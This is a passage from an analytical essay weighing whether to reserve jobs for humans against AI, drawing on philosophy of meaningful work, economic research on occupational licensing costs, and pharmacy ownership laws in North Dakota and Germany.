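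A ban may also be easier to enforce than a tax on automation. Weitzman notes that a pass-or-fail test can be much cheaper than continuous measurement. For example, an inspector can check that a mine has installed the right equipment instead of measuring what seeps into the ground. Similarly, an inspector can see whether a class has a human teacher, while a tax requires some way of counting automated tasks. But it is much harder to see whether the teacher planned the lesson herself, and for many teachers that may be the part of the job worth protecting.

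## Fairness, freedom and the right to meaningful work

Even if a government corrected every market failure, using taxes and subsidies to make firms and workers count the full costs of replacing people, some would say it had wronged the people whose jobs AI took. They think a society owes its members good work, or a fair chance of it, and that an efficient economy may not provide this. Their opponents reply that people want different things from life, and that a government should not make some people pay for what others want from a job.

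### A fair chance at good work

Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four things people get from work besides pay: excellence (developing and using skill), social contribution, community and social recognition. Each can exist without the others. A lonely gravedigger makes an important contribution but may get none of the rest.

Gheaus and Herzog treat the goods of work other than money, such as developing a skill, as a matter of justice. Many people regard these goods as an irreplaceable part of a good life, and money cannot buy them. A worker can use her wages to replace clothes she wears out on the job, but not to buy a skill the job never lets her develop. Most people also have to work for a living and have too little free time to find these goods elsewhere. As long as that is so, Gheaus and Herzog argue, people are owed a fair distribution of opportunities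 to find them in paid work. Some philosophers speak of contributive justice, which concerns who gets to contribute to society and not only who receives what.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a free market already offers opportunities for meaningful work. According to NYU lecture notes on his argument, if meaningful work lowers output, workers can accept lower wages to have it, or customers can pay more for the products. But the most menial jobs also tend to be the worst paid, according to the notes, so the people in them have little pay to give up. The market also gives the most choice to people who are young, healthy and free to move. Gheaus and Herzog note that a worker with a family, a home and roots in a town cannot easily leave when her employer makes the job worse.

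This is a good argument for caring about the quality of jobs, but a much weaker one for keeping AI out of a particular occupation. Gheaus and Herzog say nobody has a claim of justice to a specific job. On their account, an illustrator who loses her post to AI and finds fulfilling work as an art teacher has probably lost nothing that society owed her.

AI would cause an injustice if it left too few good jobs and gave people no extra free time to make up for it. Suppose 40 of every 100 jobs offer real scope for skill and contribution, and AI takes ten of them. Reserving those ten for people would bring the total back to 40, but so would improving ten dull jobs, which requires no limit on AI.

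Gheaus and Herzog accept that a basic income would also significantly weaken the case, because people could afford to leave paid work and look for these goods elsewhere. *Why Labor is Important* (2009) argues instead that a basic income is second best to a right to employment, because work is an important source of recognition. But a right to employment is only a right to have a job, and an illustrator who had to retrain as a bookkeeper would still have one.

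### Paying for other people's fulfilment

The philosopher Richard Arneson argued in 1987 that a right to meaningful work arbitrarily favours people who want satisfaction from their jobs over people who reasonably want something else. One person takes a dull job because it pays for a boat, and another because it ends when her children leave school. For Work / Against Work's *Market Socialism*, a page in a database of writing on work, quotes a later statement of the same objection, that people may reasonably pursue many other goods through their economic activity. The objection rests on liberal neutrality, the principle that a state should not base its policies on a view about which ways of life are best. About a quarter of the workers in Jacobs's survey cared most about pay and benefits, so the people this principle protects are not a small minority.

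Gheaus and Herzog reply that labour markets already favour some ways of life, because their rules suit workers who have no one to care for and mainly want money. But they concede that neutrality concerns a state's reasons, not results, so a neutral state can still have a labour market that suits some people better than others. They therefore give up strict neutrality and hold that the goods of work make people's lives go better, at least when people want them.

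In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited*, Arneson (2009) rejected his own earlier objection and accepted that justice can require a government to provide meaningful work. In *Reply to Arneson*, Keat (2009) disputed much of the article but agreed that there can be a legitimate case for state action.

The philosophical objection is therefore weaker than it once looked, but Arneson's new reasons offer little support for protecting the jobs of artists or therapists. According to Gheaus and Herzog, he wants to improve the position of unskilled workers because he gives priority to people who are badly off. A law that reserved skilled and respected occupations for people would mostly help workers who already have better jobs.

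A rule reserving meaningful work for humans would also cost customers money. Suppose a therapist charges $120 a session, and an AI system charges $10 and helps a particular client just as much. If she earns $35,000 a year and needs 20 sessions, she would pay $2,400 under the rule instead of $200. The extra $2,200 is about 6% of her income, and it might go to someone who earns twice as much.

Supporters of a rule can reply that all labour standards work like this. Safety laws, for example, raise prices for poor customers too. But safety laws cover nearly every workplace, so a cashier who pays more for a safely built house also gets a safe shop to work in. If a rule protects only therapists, the cashier pays more for therapy and gets no protection in return. Protecting many occupations would be fairer but would cost more. A subsidy from progressive taxes would move the cost from the client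 to richer taxpayers, though it would still favour therapists over cashiers.

### Whether a good life needs a job

The philosopher John Danaher doubts that losing jobs would be a loss. In an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, he considers much the same goods as Gheaus and Herzog but reaches a different conclusion. People also find excellence, company and status in hobbies and volunteering, and he thinks they would find more there if they did not have to earn a living. He also considers paid work "structurally bad" because most workers have little control over what they do and answer to a boss. Susskind, who shares some of this view, has called work "the new opium" because it gives people a burst of purpose and distracts them from looking for meaning elsewhere.

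*Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (Cordasco and Véliz, 2025) cites a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85% of people did not feel engaged with their jobs. In the European survey, however, the median worker scored about 90 out of 100 for meaning. People can evidently find a job worthwhile without feeling much enthusiasm for it day to day, so the poll is weak evidence that they would not miss their work.

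Cordasco and Véliz suggest that people could instead play games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses not to, so a machine that gets it there faster takes nothing from her. People could also try to excel as friends, parents and citizens, and sit on citizens' assemblies that they now have no time for. Cordasco and Véliz admit that a life of games alone might feel empty.

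*All Play and No Work?* raises a harder problem for Danaher. People value philosophy, research and art for their own sake, but if AI also does these more efficiently, human efforts may come to seem pointless. Retreating to games would not solve this problem. Cea, Lueje Seeger and Wachter, in *Technological Unemployment and Meaning in Life*, agree with him that people can find meaning outside paid work, but they too criticise the "virtual utopia" he recommends.

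In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns imagine that machines do most paid and unpaid work and that the state gives everyone an income. They define work as activity that is useful or necessary to other people, which includes raising a child but not jogging. They conclude that people could still have the income, excellence, community and meaning that work can provide, but that most would lose the chance to make a social contribution. Someone could build a house for fun, but nobody would need her to, because robots could build one for anyone who wanted it.

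They doubt that this loss would matter much in the long run. People value contributing because they depend on one another, and if machines ended that dependence, the value might fade too. This is plausible for people born into such a world, but it assumes that nobody would depend on the owners of the machines. If people did, they might have good reason to want something to offer in return.

Automation would also end some work that few people would miss. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns note that in the United States, Black workers are 39% more likely than white workers to be injured at work, and Hispanic workers 27% more likely, because they more often have dangerous jobs. A limit on AI in mining or construction would keep people in danger, even if it protected a strong sense of vocation.

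### Care that people would still owe each other

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think affective care, which meets emotional needs, is one kind of work that would remain. They think robots might do most functional care, such as feeding and cleaning, but cannot give affective care because they cannot love or sympathise. The two kinds of care are also hard to separate; a parent changing a nappy, for example, talks to the baby and looks her in the eye.

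Althorpe and Finneron-Burns worry less about keeping care work for people than about sharing it fairly. Women now do most of it, and free time alone may not change that. In the figures they cite, fathers who stayed at home while their partners earned the income did 19 hours of childcare a week, and the partners did 21. Some of those fathers may have been ill or looking for work, but the figures are not evidence that men without jobs take over the care. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns would consider a compulsory care service in which everyone does a share, though they acknowledge that some people would be bad at it.

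Unlike a human-only rule that preserves a calling, this would oblige people to do work they might prefer to avoid, for the sake of the children and old people who need them. The argument also depends on what counts as care. A lonely man may feel comforted by a machine, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns would have to say that he still lacks something because nobody actually cares about him. Many people would agree, though the man himself might not.

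### The generation in between

People who have built their lives around an occupation might miss it, even if people who grow up without jobs may not. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, focuses on the period in which AI has taken many jobs but most people still work. He accepts Susskind's point that the link between work and meaning depends on time and place, but argues that it also counts against Susskind, because people in this period live at a time and in a place where work matters.

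Scripter's main argument concerns how people come to find things meaningful. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking that gives someone a reason to go on living, and on Christine Korsgaard's idea of a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself. Both take years to form, and nobody can replace them at will. A designer who loses her work might know that music is worthwhile but lack both the training and the desire to play. Good sources of meaning may therefore exist that a particular person cannot draw on, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem.

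He also distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source. If self-driving lorries replaced long-distance drivers within a few years, a driver whose life centred on the work would suffer both, because he would lose his job and be unable to find driving work at another firm. A basic income would pay his bills but would not restore the meaning he had lost.

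Scripter's argument is conceptual and includes no data on how many people would fail to adapt. Retirement offers a partial test, since it also ends a working identity, often abruptly. Hetschko and colleagues found that Germans who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. But people see retirement coming, their friends respect it, and a retired driver can still meet other drivers at the depot. The evidence suggests that losing an occupation need not do lasting harm when the loss is expected and carries no shame, conditions that a wave of layoffs would not meet.

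If Scripter is right, a limit on AI should be temporary and should protect people whose identity is already tied to the work. Suppose an occupation has 20,000 workers spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and a law lets them all stay until 65 but allows AI to do the rest of the work. Half of them would remain after 20 years, and none after 40. The law would soften the blow to current workers and let the occupational identity disappear gradually, so fewer people would have built their lives around the work by the time it was gone.

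Such a rule would miss some of the people who lose the most. An art-school graduate who has drawn since childhood may have as strong a ground project as any employed illustrator, but she has no job for the law to protect. In the American and French figures, most of the change so far comes from firms not hiring young people like her.

### When workers know why they still have jobs

Cordasco and Véliz argue that a limit on AI would defeat its own purpose. Suppose a state develops AI but forbids it wherever it would threaten people's professional identity. A janitor proud of supporting his family would know that a machine could clean better and that the state could support his family without his wages. He might feel that he kept his job as a favour. A radiologist who wants fewer people to die of cancer would have a reason to campaign for a machine to replace her.

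Stopping the development of AI altogether would avoid this, since nobody could be sure that machines would have done better. But Cordasco and Véliz think that countries would not agree to stop, and that people would lose too many of AI's benefits if development stopped.

Workers might still take pride in the work they do, or persuade themselves that they do it better than a machine. Cordasco and Véliz reply that the janitor's work would no longer be a real contribution, and that pride based on a false belief has little value. They make an exception for people who enjoy the activity itself, such as Sherlock Holmes, who could happily go on solving mysteries even if software solved them faster.

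The argument is strongest for jobs like the radiologist's, where the worker mainly wants a result that the machine delivers better. But it rests on intuitions about how people would feel, some of which researchers could test by asking people whose jobs already depend on public policy, such as heavily subsidized farmers. It also applies only when workers believe the rule exists for their sake. A teacher who thinks the law requires human teachers because children need them has no reason to feel like a charity case. A legislature that wanted to preserve teachers' sense of vocation might therefore do best to say it was protecting pupils, whether or not that was its real reason.

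A rule would also do little for people like the scientist overtaken by AlphaFold, who are troubled by what the machine can do. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*, an online essay, describes the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Although no machine had been given his place, he later retired, saying that he could no longer enjoy the game.

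### Why artists and not lift operators?

A legislature that accepted the case for a limit would still have to decide which jobs to cover. Many people would want to include artists and therapists and leave out typists and lift operators, but it is hard to find a principle that does this.

**Skill.** The essay that discusses Lee develops this answer most fully. It builds on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and rewards that people can get only by taking part. MacIntyre counts architecture as a practice but not bricklaying, and farming but not planting turnips. The essay separates standards with one right answer, such as correct spelling, from standards that people can meet in countless ways, such as beauty or a persuasive argument. It argues that AI may do the spelling but people should do the rest, including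 the first draft, because someone who edits a machine's draft is only responding to choices already made.

This test explains why a typist differs from a novelist, but it leads to some odd results. The essay treats deciding whether a tumour is malignant as a question with one right answer, so the test could let AI take over the central part of a radiologist's job, despite her long training, while protecting the job of someone who designs cigarette advertisements. A bricklayer repairing an old wall has many choices to make, even though MacIntyre doesn't count bricklaying as a practice. The test therefore works better for tasks than for occupations, and a law based on it would have to control how each writer or architect used software. The essay proposes asking people to explain their choices while the finished work is hidden from them. A teacher could do this with a student, but an inspector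 could hardly do it with a whole profession.

Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *Good Work* that work can be a genuine good in people's lives when they care about doing something for others. But if contributing to others were the reason to keep AI out of some jobs, refuse collectors would have a stronger claim to protection than novelists, because, as Gheaus and Herzog point out, unskilled work such as collecting rubbish is often the most necessary. Contribution also becomes a weak reason to protect a job once a machine can meet the same need. The argument still applies where the other person needs a human being, as a client may need a therapist who actually cares. A rule keeping AI out of that work would then be for the client's sake, and it would last only as long as clients needed it.

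Scripter's argument from identity applies to anyone who has built a life around a job, and his own example is a lorry driver. Jacobs found that attachment to work is spread fairly evenly across occupations, so identity can't be used to choose which jobs to keep AI out of. A typist with 30 years' experience had as good a claim to protection as an illustrator has now. Identity is a better reason to give displaced people time and help, whatever their job was, than to protect particular jobs.

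**Political voice.** Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, two business-school professors whom Scripter discusses, argue that jobs give people a way to influence society, which unemployed people would lose. Workers who can strike also have power over those who depend on them. These are serious reasons to worry about a country in which few people work, but they have little to do with how meaningful a job is. For example, a strike by lorry drivers can empty supermarkets, while a strike by freelance illustrators would cause little disruption.

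The table applies the four answers to five jobs. The entries are rough judgements.

| Job | Many ways to do it well | Needs a human being | Central to the worker's identity | Gives workers political power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Yes | For many clients | For some | Little |
| Illustrator | Yes | For a few customers | For some | Little |
| Radiologist | In part | Rarely | For some | Some |
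| Lorry driver | In part | No | For some | A lot |
| Typist | No | No | For some | Little |

The law would protect none of these workers if it required a job to meet all four conditions. Requiring only one would protect all of them, because every job is central to somebody's identity. Requiring both skill and the need for a human being would protect therapists, nurses and teachers of young children, but not most illustrators.

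To add illustrators to the protected occupations, a legislature would have to either decide that art is worth more than driving, which a neutral state may not do, or appeal to the public's stronger objections to machines making art. It could measure those objections, but it would then be protecting the occupations that other people care about, whether or not the workers in them have the most to lose.

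## Occupational licensing and what it costs

American states already require occupational licences for therapists, nurses and teachers of young children, which protects them from competition from other people but not from AI. Economists' estimates of what licensing costs are a useful guide to the cost of protecting an occupation, although part of that cost comes from keeping people out, which a limit on AI would not do.

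"Occupational Licensing in the United States" (Janna Johnson, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) reviews the research on licensing. About 30 million Americans, more than a fifth of the workforce, need a licence to do their jobs, up from about 5% in 1950. Teachers and nurses make up nearly 20% of licensed workers. But 22 states license auctioneers, three license interior designers, and Louisiana licensed florists from 1939 until 2024.

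### How a licence works

People must spend time and money to get a licence before they can earn anything in a licensed occupation. The average American licence takes 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees, according to *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026), a paper from R Street, a think tank that favours deregulation. The fees matter much less than the year of lost earnings. Some people decide the job is not worth the wait, and others cannot afford to wait. With fewer workers to choose from, customers pay more, so wages rise. Licensed workers also work slightly longer hours, because each hour pays better.

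Better quality can offset some of this. Training may improve people's work, and its cost may put off those who aren't serious about the job. Customers often cannot tell a good electrician from a bad one in advance, so an electrician who trained voluntarily would struggle to prove it. If customers trust licensed workers more, they will pay them more, which draws people back into the occupation. Employment can therefore end up lower or higher than without the licence. Johnson adds that customers may pay more because they believe the licence guarantees quality, even if it does not.

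When a state introduces a licence or makes one stricter, it usually exempts workers who already have the job from the new requirements, so they get the higher pay without the extra training.

### Comparing states that license a job with states that do not

Minnesota licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses hundreds of such differences to estimate the effects of licensing. It compares each occupation with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. For example, if dental assistants earned 20% more in Minnesota than in Wisconsin, but workers in other jobs also earned 5% more in Minnesota, the estimated effect of licensing on earnings would be about 15%.

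One study found that licensing an occupation raised hourly wages by 15%, raised weekly hours by 3%, and reduced the number of people in the occupation by 29%. Employment of people aged 25 or younger fell by 48%. Workers entered the occupation about a year later than they otherwise would have.

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the delay in getting a licence costs a new worker about 11% of lifetime income, and that higher wages make up a little under 60% of that loss. A worker who would have earned $1 million would lose about $113,000, get back about $65,000 and end up about $48,000 worse off. Customers came closer to breaking even. If the price of a service rises from $100 to $115, they value the improvement at about $12, so they lose about $3.

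To add up the gains and losses, Kleiner and Soltas measure occupational surplus, the total gain to workers and customers from trade in an occupation's services. With the values they use in their main estimate, their formula comes to roughly this:

Change in surplus = (change in employment ÷ 3) + (0.6 × change in total pay)

The employment term measures how workers fared, because as many people would have entered the occupation as before if higher pay had fully covered the cost of the licence. The total pay term measures how customers fared, because they would have kept spending as much on the service if they had thought the improvement was worth the higher price. The numbers 3 and 0.6 depend mainly on estimates of how readily workers change occupations and customers change services, which Kleiner and Soltas took from earlier research.

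The main estimate is a loss of about 12% of surplus, which corresponds to a fall of about 24% in employment and 6% in total pay. In an occupation with $100 million of surplus, workers would lose about $8 million (24% ÷ 3) and customers about $3.6 million (0.6 × 6%), or about 70% and 30% of the total loss. Because states exempt existing workers, the workers' share falls on people who enter later.

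The 12% is uncertain. It assumes a smaller fall in employment than the 29% Kleiner and Soltas report elsewhere, although they also found falls of about 25% in two other versions of the analysis. With 29%, the formula would give a loss of about $16 million. The loss ranges from $8 million to $22 million under other plausible assumptions about how readily workers and customers switch, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly $1 million to $22 million. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within a state, the fall in employment shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

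Research that follows states over time is more favourable to licensing. Johnson describes a study by Nicholas Carollo, who used differences in when states introduced licences. He found wages only 4% higher 25 years after licensing began, and modest increases in employment.

### What the 12% covers

Kleiner and Soltas's estimate applies only to occupations that some states license and others do not, such as dispensing opticians, who need a license in 21 of the 50 states. It leaves out doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses, and cashiers, whom none does. Customers seem to value licensing more in occupations where it is more common. Extending that pattern, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing raises what customers will pay by about 50% in occupations that every state licenses, enough to make it worthwhile, and not at all in occupations that no state licenses.

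The estimate also leaves out effects on third parties, such as neighbours whose homes burn down because a flat was badly wired. For licensing to produce a net gain, the benefit to third parties would have to be worth about 9% of the price for each year of required training. Customers value that year at about 6%. Kleiner and Soltas think so large a benefit is implausible for jobs like hairdressing, but they have little evidence either way.

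The formula counts non-monetary value. In the model, people choose an occupation partly because they like the work, and if they like it a lot, only a heavy burden drives them away. The same fall in employment therefore means a bigger loss in an occupation that people love. With the strongest attachment Kleiner and Soltas consider, the loss is about 20% instead of 12%, and workers bear more than 80% of it. A licence would be an odd way to protect meaningful work, because it would turn away some of the people who find the work meaningful.

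However, licensing may mostly turn away less committed workers. Kleiner and Soltas sorted workers by how often people of their age, sex and background change occupations. Licensing halved employment among the quarter with the highest rates but had almost no effect among the half with the lowest. Customers might well prefer workers who would have chosen the job anyway.

Licensing is just as common in many other countries. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) surveyed 44 of them and found that a typical country licenses about 25% of its workers, with shares ranging from 14% in Denmark to 42.5% in India. Licensed workers earned between 6% and 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. Countries with more licensing tend to be poorer and have weaker governance, but this may be because governments that cannot police quality in other ways rely on licences.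 The figures also depend on workers correctly reporting whether they need a licence.

### Evidence on quality

Licensing laws are supposed to protect customers, but most studies find that they do little to improve measured quality. Johnson lists attempts to measure quality by online reviews of home repairs, how well Uber drivers drive and how accurate company accounts are. In *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026) compared consumer ratings across 38 occupations and found that licensing was generally not associated with higher ratings and was sometimes associated with lower ones.

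Older studies have more varied results. *Appendix C*, from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, lists one study in which licensing estate agents improved quality, judged by consumer complaints, and one on dentists with mixed results. It also lists a study of New York City schools in which teachers' certification made no difference to pupils' test scores.

Quality is hard to measure, and a badly built bridge may stand for decades before anyone finds the fault. Most studies also cover jobs that only some states license, where the case for protecting customers is weakest. The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from midwives. States began licensing them at different times between 1900 and 1940, and the laws cut maternal deaths by about 8%. Deaths in childbirth are easier to count than poor work by a barber, and customers have much more reason to pay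 to avoid them.

### Who runs the boards

A legislature that creates a licence usually leaves the details to a board, which members of the occupation often control. Economists call it capture when the people a regulator is supposed to control end up directing it.

Practitioners often ask for licensing themselves, while future entrants and customers seldom have an association to represent them. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traced licensing laws from 1870 to 2020. States licensed riskier occupations earlier, which suggests that safety mattered. But founding a professional association in a state also raised the chance of a licence within five years by 20 percentage points.

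On his blog Conversable Economist, the economist Timothy Taylor compares supporters of licensing to the "Baptists and bootleggers" who both backed limits on alcohol, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the limits were good for business. A law against AI teachers could similarly unite parents worried about their children and teachers worried about their pay.

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, sat in on dozens of board meetings in Nashville for a book on licensing. In the Hoover Institution's *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* (2026), an interview about the book, she describes veterinary technicians who wanted to offer pet-sitting with medical care, such as injections that owners already gave at home. The veterinarians on the board blocked the idea because a veterinarian would not be on site to supervise. Another board required drug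 and alcohol counsellors to complete 1,500 hours of supervised therapy in the 1990s, then raised the figure to 3,000 and later to 6,000, about as long as a three-year medical residency.

These cases come from one observer and mostly from one state, so they cannot show how often boards act this way. Allensworth defends licensing in principle, because without it some patients would choose bad doctors and be harmed. She would accept a voluntary certificate instead of a license for court reporters, because lawyers hire them repeatedly and can judge their work.

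The best-known court case on capture is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held most of the seats on the state's dental board. When non-dentists began offering cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent them letters ordering them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission objected, and the board replied that, as a state agency, it was exempt from competition law. The Supreme Court ruled against the board, holding that a board controlled by members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. A legislature can still write the same exclusion into law.

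### Excluding people and excluding machines

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by keeping some out. A limit on AI keeps out machines instead, so it leaves more people in the occupation, at least where AI would otherwise have replaced workers and not helped them win more customers. Most of the loss Kleiner and Soltas found comes from years of compulsory training that higher wages do not make up for. A human-only rule requires no training, so the 12% is not a forecast of the loss from such a rule.

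| | Occupational licence | Limit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes | People without the required training | Machines |
| People in the occupation | Probably fewer, though studies disagree | More, where AI would replace them |
| Pay | Higher | Higher than with AI competing |
| Prices | Higher | Higher, if AI is cheaper |
| New workers | Must train for longer | Find more openings, unless they also need a licence |
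| Quality | May rise through training | Depends on whether people or machines do the work better |

A limit on AI could cost customers far more than a licence that raises wages by 15%. If a rule keeps the $60,000 illustrator in work when AI could replace her for $10,000, the drawings cost six times as much.

The illustrator does gain, however, whereas the licences that Kleiner and Soltas studied left new workers, and probably customers, worse off. A limit on AI is therefore more likely than a licence to help the people in the occupation, but it costs customers more as AI gets cheaper.

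New workers would share in the gain only if they could enter the occupation. If keeping AI out of therapy created enough demand for 200 more therapists, and anyone could qualify in a few weeks, 200 more people would soon be working as therapists. If qualifying took years, the existing therapists would charge more in the meantime. If the number of training places were fixed, they could keep charging more.

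American medicine comes close to this. Taylor cites the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, who found that between 1980 and 2025 the population grew by 50% but first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. There are more than two applicants for each place. The country has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A rule reserving diagnosis for doctors would protect an occupation that is already short of workers, so patients might wait longer while few extra doctors found work.

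### How licence holders could keep AI out

Licences also reserve particular tasks for licence holders, and these rules are the closest precedent for a human-only rule. In many American states, nurse practitioners, who have advanced training in diagnosing and treating common illnesses, may work only under a doctor's oversight. Johnson reviews what happened in states that dropped this requirement. Routine check-ups for children were cheaper where nurse practitioners could do them alone, and infant mortality did not change. Nurse practitioners' wages rose and doctors' wages fell, and the same happened with dental hygienists and dentists.

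Reserving those tasks for doctors had therefore raised prices and moved income to the better-paid occupation, with no measurable benefit to patients. If a state let AI do the check-ups instead, prices might fall too, but the income doctors lost would go to patients and AI companies rather than nurses. The results don't show whether AI would be as safe, since nurse practitioners are trained clinicians.

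A licensing law has to define the work it covers, and whoever interprets the definition can use it to keep AI out of that work. The dentists in North Carolina argued that whitening teeth was dentistry. A board of therapists could argue that a chatbot that discusses a user's depression is practising therapy without a licence. The board would not need a new law, though some legislatures have begun adding AI to their licensing laws. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, a board run by therapists would be safer from a competition lawsuit if state officials reviewed its decisions.

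Occupations without a licence, such as illustration, cannot use licensing law to keep AI out. If licensing boards decide where AI may work, they will protect occupations that organised long ago, whether or not their members care most about the work. A chatbot is also harder to stop than a teeth-whitening kiosk, and even taxi licences often failed to keep out ride-hailing apps.

Licensing boards might have good reasons to exclude AI, because a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user could do serious harm. But board members would also profit from the exclusion, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether safety or profit had motivated them. Johnson suggests taking incumbents' warnings seriously, since they know the work best, while remembering how much they stand to lose.

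### Licences in the way of displaced workers

Licensing can also block people who lose their jobs to machines from entering a new occupation. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson, 2023) found that a licence reduces the chance that a worker enters an occupation by 2.2 percentage points (24%), from about 9% to 7%. Fees and minimum requirements for age and education explain most of the effect. Licensing did not significantly change how many people left an occupation.

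In an essay on AI and jobs, R Street argues that states should respond to AI by cutting back occupational licensing. It cites economists who found that doing so can offset "more than 90%" of the harm automation does to workers' ability to move up the income ladder.

The description fits a working paper by Vincent Geloso, Pradyot Sharma and Alicia Plemmons, but the figure does not. Geloso summarises the paper in *Regulatory Burden Falls Hardest on the Poor*, published in The Daily Economy. They looked at how children born in the 1980s fared in 600 areas of the United States, and how far industrial robots had spread in each. States with lighter licensing avoided 49% to 85% of the harm to income mobility from robots. If a given number of robots lowered a poor child's eventual place in the income ranking by two percentage points in a state with strict licensing, the same number would lower it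 by 0.3 to one point in a state with light licensing.

That is still a large difference, and it supports R Street's broader claim that lighter licensing is associated with less harm. It is weaker evidence for reform, because the study compares states that already had different rules, and states with light licensing may differ in other ways that help displaced workers, such as lower taxes or faster-growing industries. The study also concerns factory robots and the next generation's incomes. Factory workers replaced by robots could look for jobs that robots could not do, whereas AI may reach many of the licensed jobs too.

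Licences will still matter in the jobs that remain. Suppose a teacher lost her job to AI and wanted to become an addiction counsellor, a job in which clients may well want a human. She would face the 6,000 hours of supervised therapy that Allensworth saw a board require.

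## Pharmacy ownership limits

North Dakota, Germany and several other places require a pharmacy to belong to a pharmacist or to a company that pharmacists control. A supermarket or an investment fund therefore cannot open one.

The usual justification for these limits is that a pharmacist who owns the shop has to follow a professional code as well as make money. Suppose filling a prescription that looks forged would earn the shop $200. If the owner fills it, she may lose her licence and her living, while an outside investor would risk only money. An employed pharmacist would also risk her licence, but the manager pressing her to sell more might not have one.

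But in the same example, the owner keeps the $200, while a salaried employee gets none of it. Owning the pharmacy therefore gives a pharmacist more reason to sell as well as more reason to refuse, and only evidence can show which matters more.

None of this concerns what pharmacists get out of their work. But an ownership limit means that more of them run their own business, which some may value for reasons besides profit.

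### North Dakota

Under North Dakota's 1963 law, a company can get a pharmacy permit only if registered pharmacists own most of its stock, work in the pharmacy and are responsible for running it. The state's pharmacy board refused a permit to Snyder's Drug Stores because Red Owl Stores, a supermarket chain, owned all of its common stock, and nobody had shown that any Red Owl shareholder was a pharmacist registered in the state.

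Snyder's won in the North Dakota Supreme Court, which relied on *Liggett Co. v. Baldridge*, a 1928 decision that struck down a stricter law of the same kind. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling and overruled *Liggett*. It said it would "not substitute its own judgment" for the state's view of what the public needed.

The case then went back to the state court, which upheld the law in 1974. According to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature, one reason the court found reasonable was that professional standards require pharmacists to care about the quantity and quality of their stock and equipment, a concern that an owner from outside the profession might not share. The judges asked only whether such reasons made sense, so their decision is not evidence that pharmacists run better pharmacies.

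No other state has followed North Dakota. CVS and the regional chain Thrifty White were still operating there in 2010 because the law had exempted their existing businesses (Pew Charitable Trusts 2010). The American Economic Liberties Project's *Tools to Challenge Big Medicine*, which recommends the law to other states, says that it has left North Dakota without any chain pharmacies, which was wrong at least in 2010.

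Large retailers repeatedly tried to get the law repealed. The legislature rejected repeal several times, most recently in 2011, and in 2014 supporters of repeal took the question to voters. Walmart gave their campaign more than $2 million, according to Fox Business' *Voters next week to finally decide fate of unique 1963 North Dakota*, and both sides said their position would make medicines cheaper. About 60% voted to keep the law, Governing's *North Dakota Defeats Walmart-Led Effort to Overturn Pharmacy Laws* reported.

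ILSR, a group that campaigns for local ownership, claims that pharmacy care in North Dakota beats care in other states on every key measure, including cost. Even if the figures are right, they compare one thinly populated state with 49 others, and many things besides the ownership law could explain the difference. The vote does show that most voters were willing to keep a half-century-old restriction on business, against a well-funded opponent, although it might have been costing them money.

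### Germany and DocMorris

German law also lets only pharmacists own pharmacies. Since 2004 an owner has been able to run a main shop and up to three branches. In 2006 the state of Saarland nevertheless allowed DocMorris, a Dutch mail-order company, to open a pharmacy in Saarbrücken. Pharmacists and their professional bodies challenged the permit, and a German court asked the European Court of Justice whether the ownership rule violated freedom of establishment, the right of businesses from one EU country to set up in another.

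In May 2009 the European court accepted that the rule restricted this freedom but held that protecting public health justified it. The court reasoned that pharmacists want to make a profit like everyone else, but that their training and the knowledge that misconduct could end their careers restrain them. A country did not have to wait for proof that other owners would do harm. It also did not have to settle for a law guaranteeing the independence of employed pharmacists, because it could reasonably fear that owners would ignore it. On the same day the court upheld a similar rule in Italy.

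Like the American judges in 1973, the European judges left the choice to legislatures. EU law permits ownership limits without requiring them, so neighbouring countries can have opposite rules.

In 2000 DocMorris began posting medicines to German customers from the Netherlands, where, unlike in Germany, companies may own pharmacies. In 2003 the European court ruled that Germany could ban the posting of prescription medicines but not of non-prescription ones. Germany then legalised posting both. In 2016 the court ruled that Germany could not impose its fixed prices for prescription medicines on pharmacies in other EU countries, so DocMorris could offer discounts that German pharmacists could not legally match. Germany banned those discounts again in 2020, but only for patients with public health insurance.

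DocMorris belonged to the drug wholesaler Celesio from 2007 and then to a Swiss company, Zur Rose, from 2012. Germans could therefore buy from a pharmacy owned by outside investors, although German law did not allow such a pharmacy to open in Germany.

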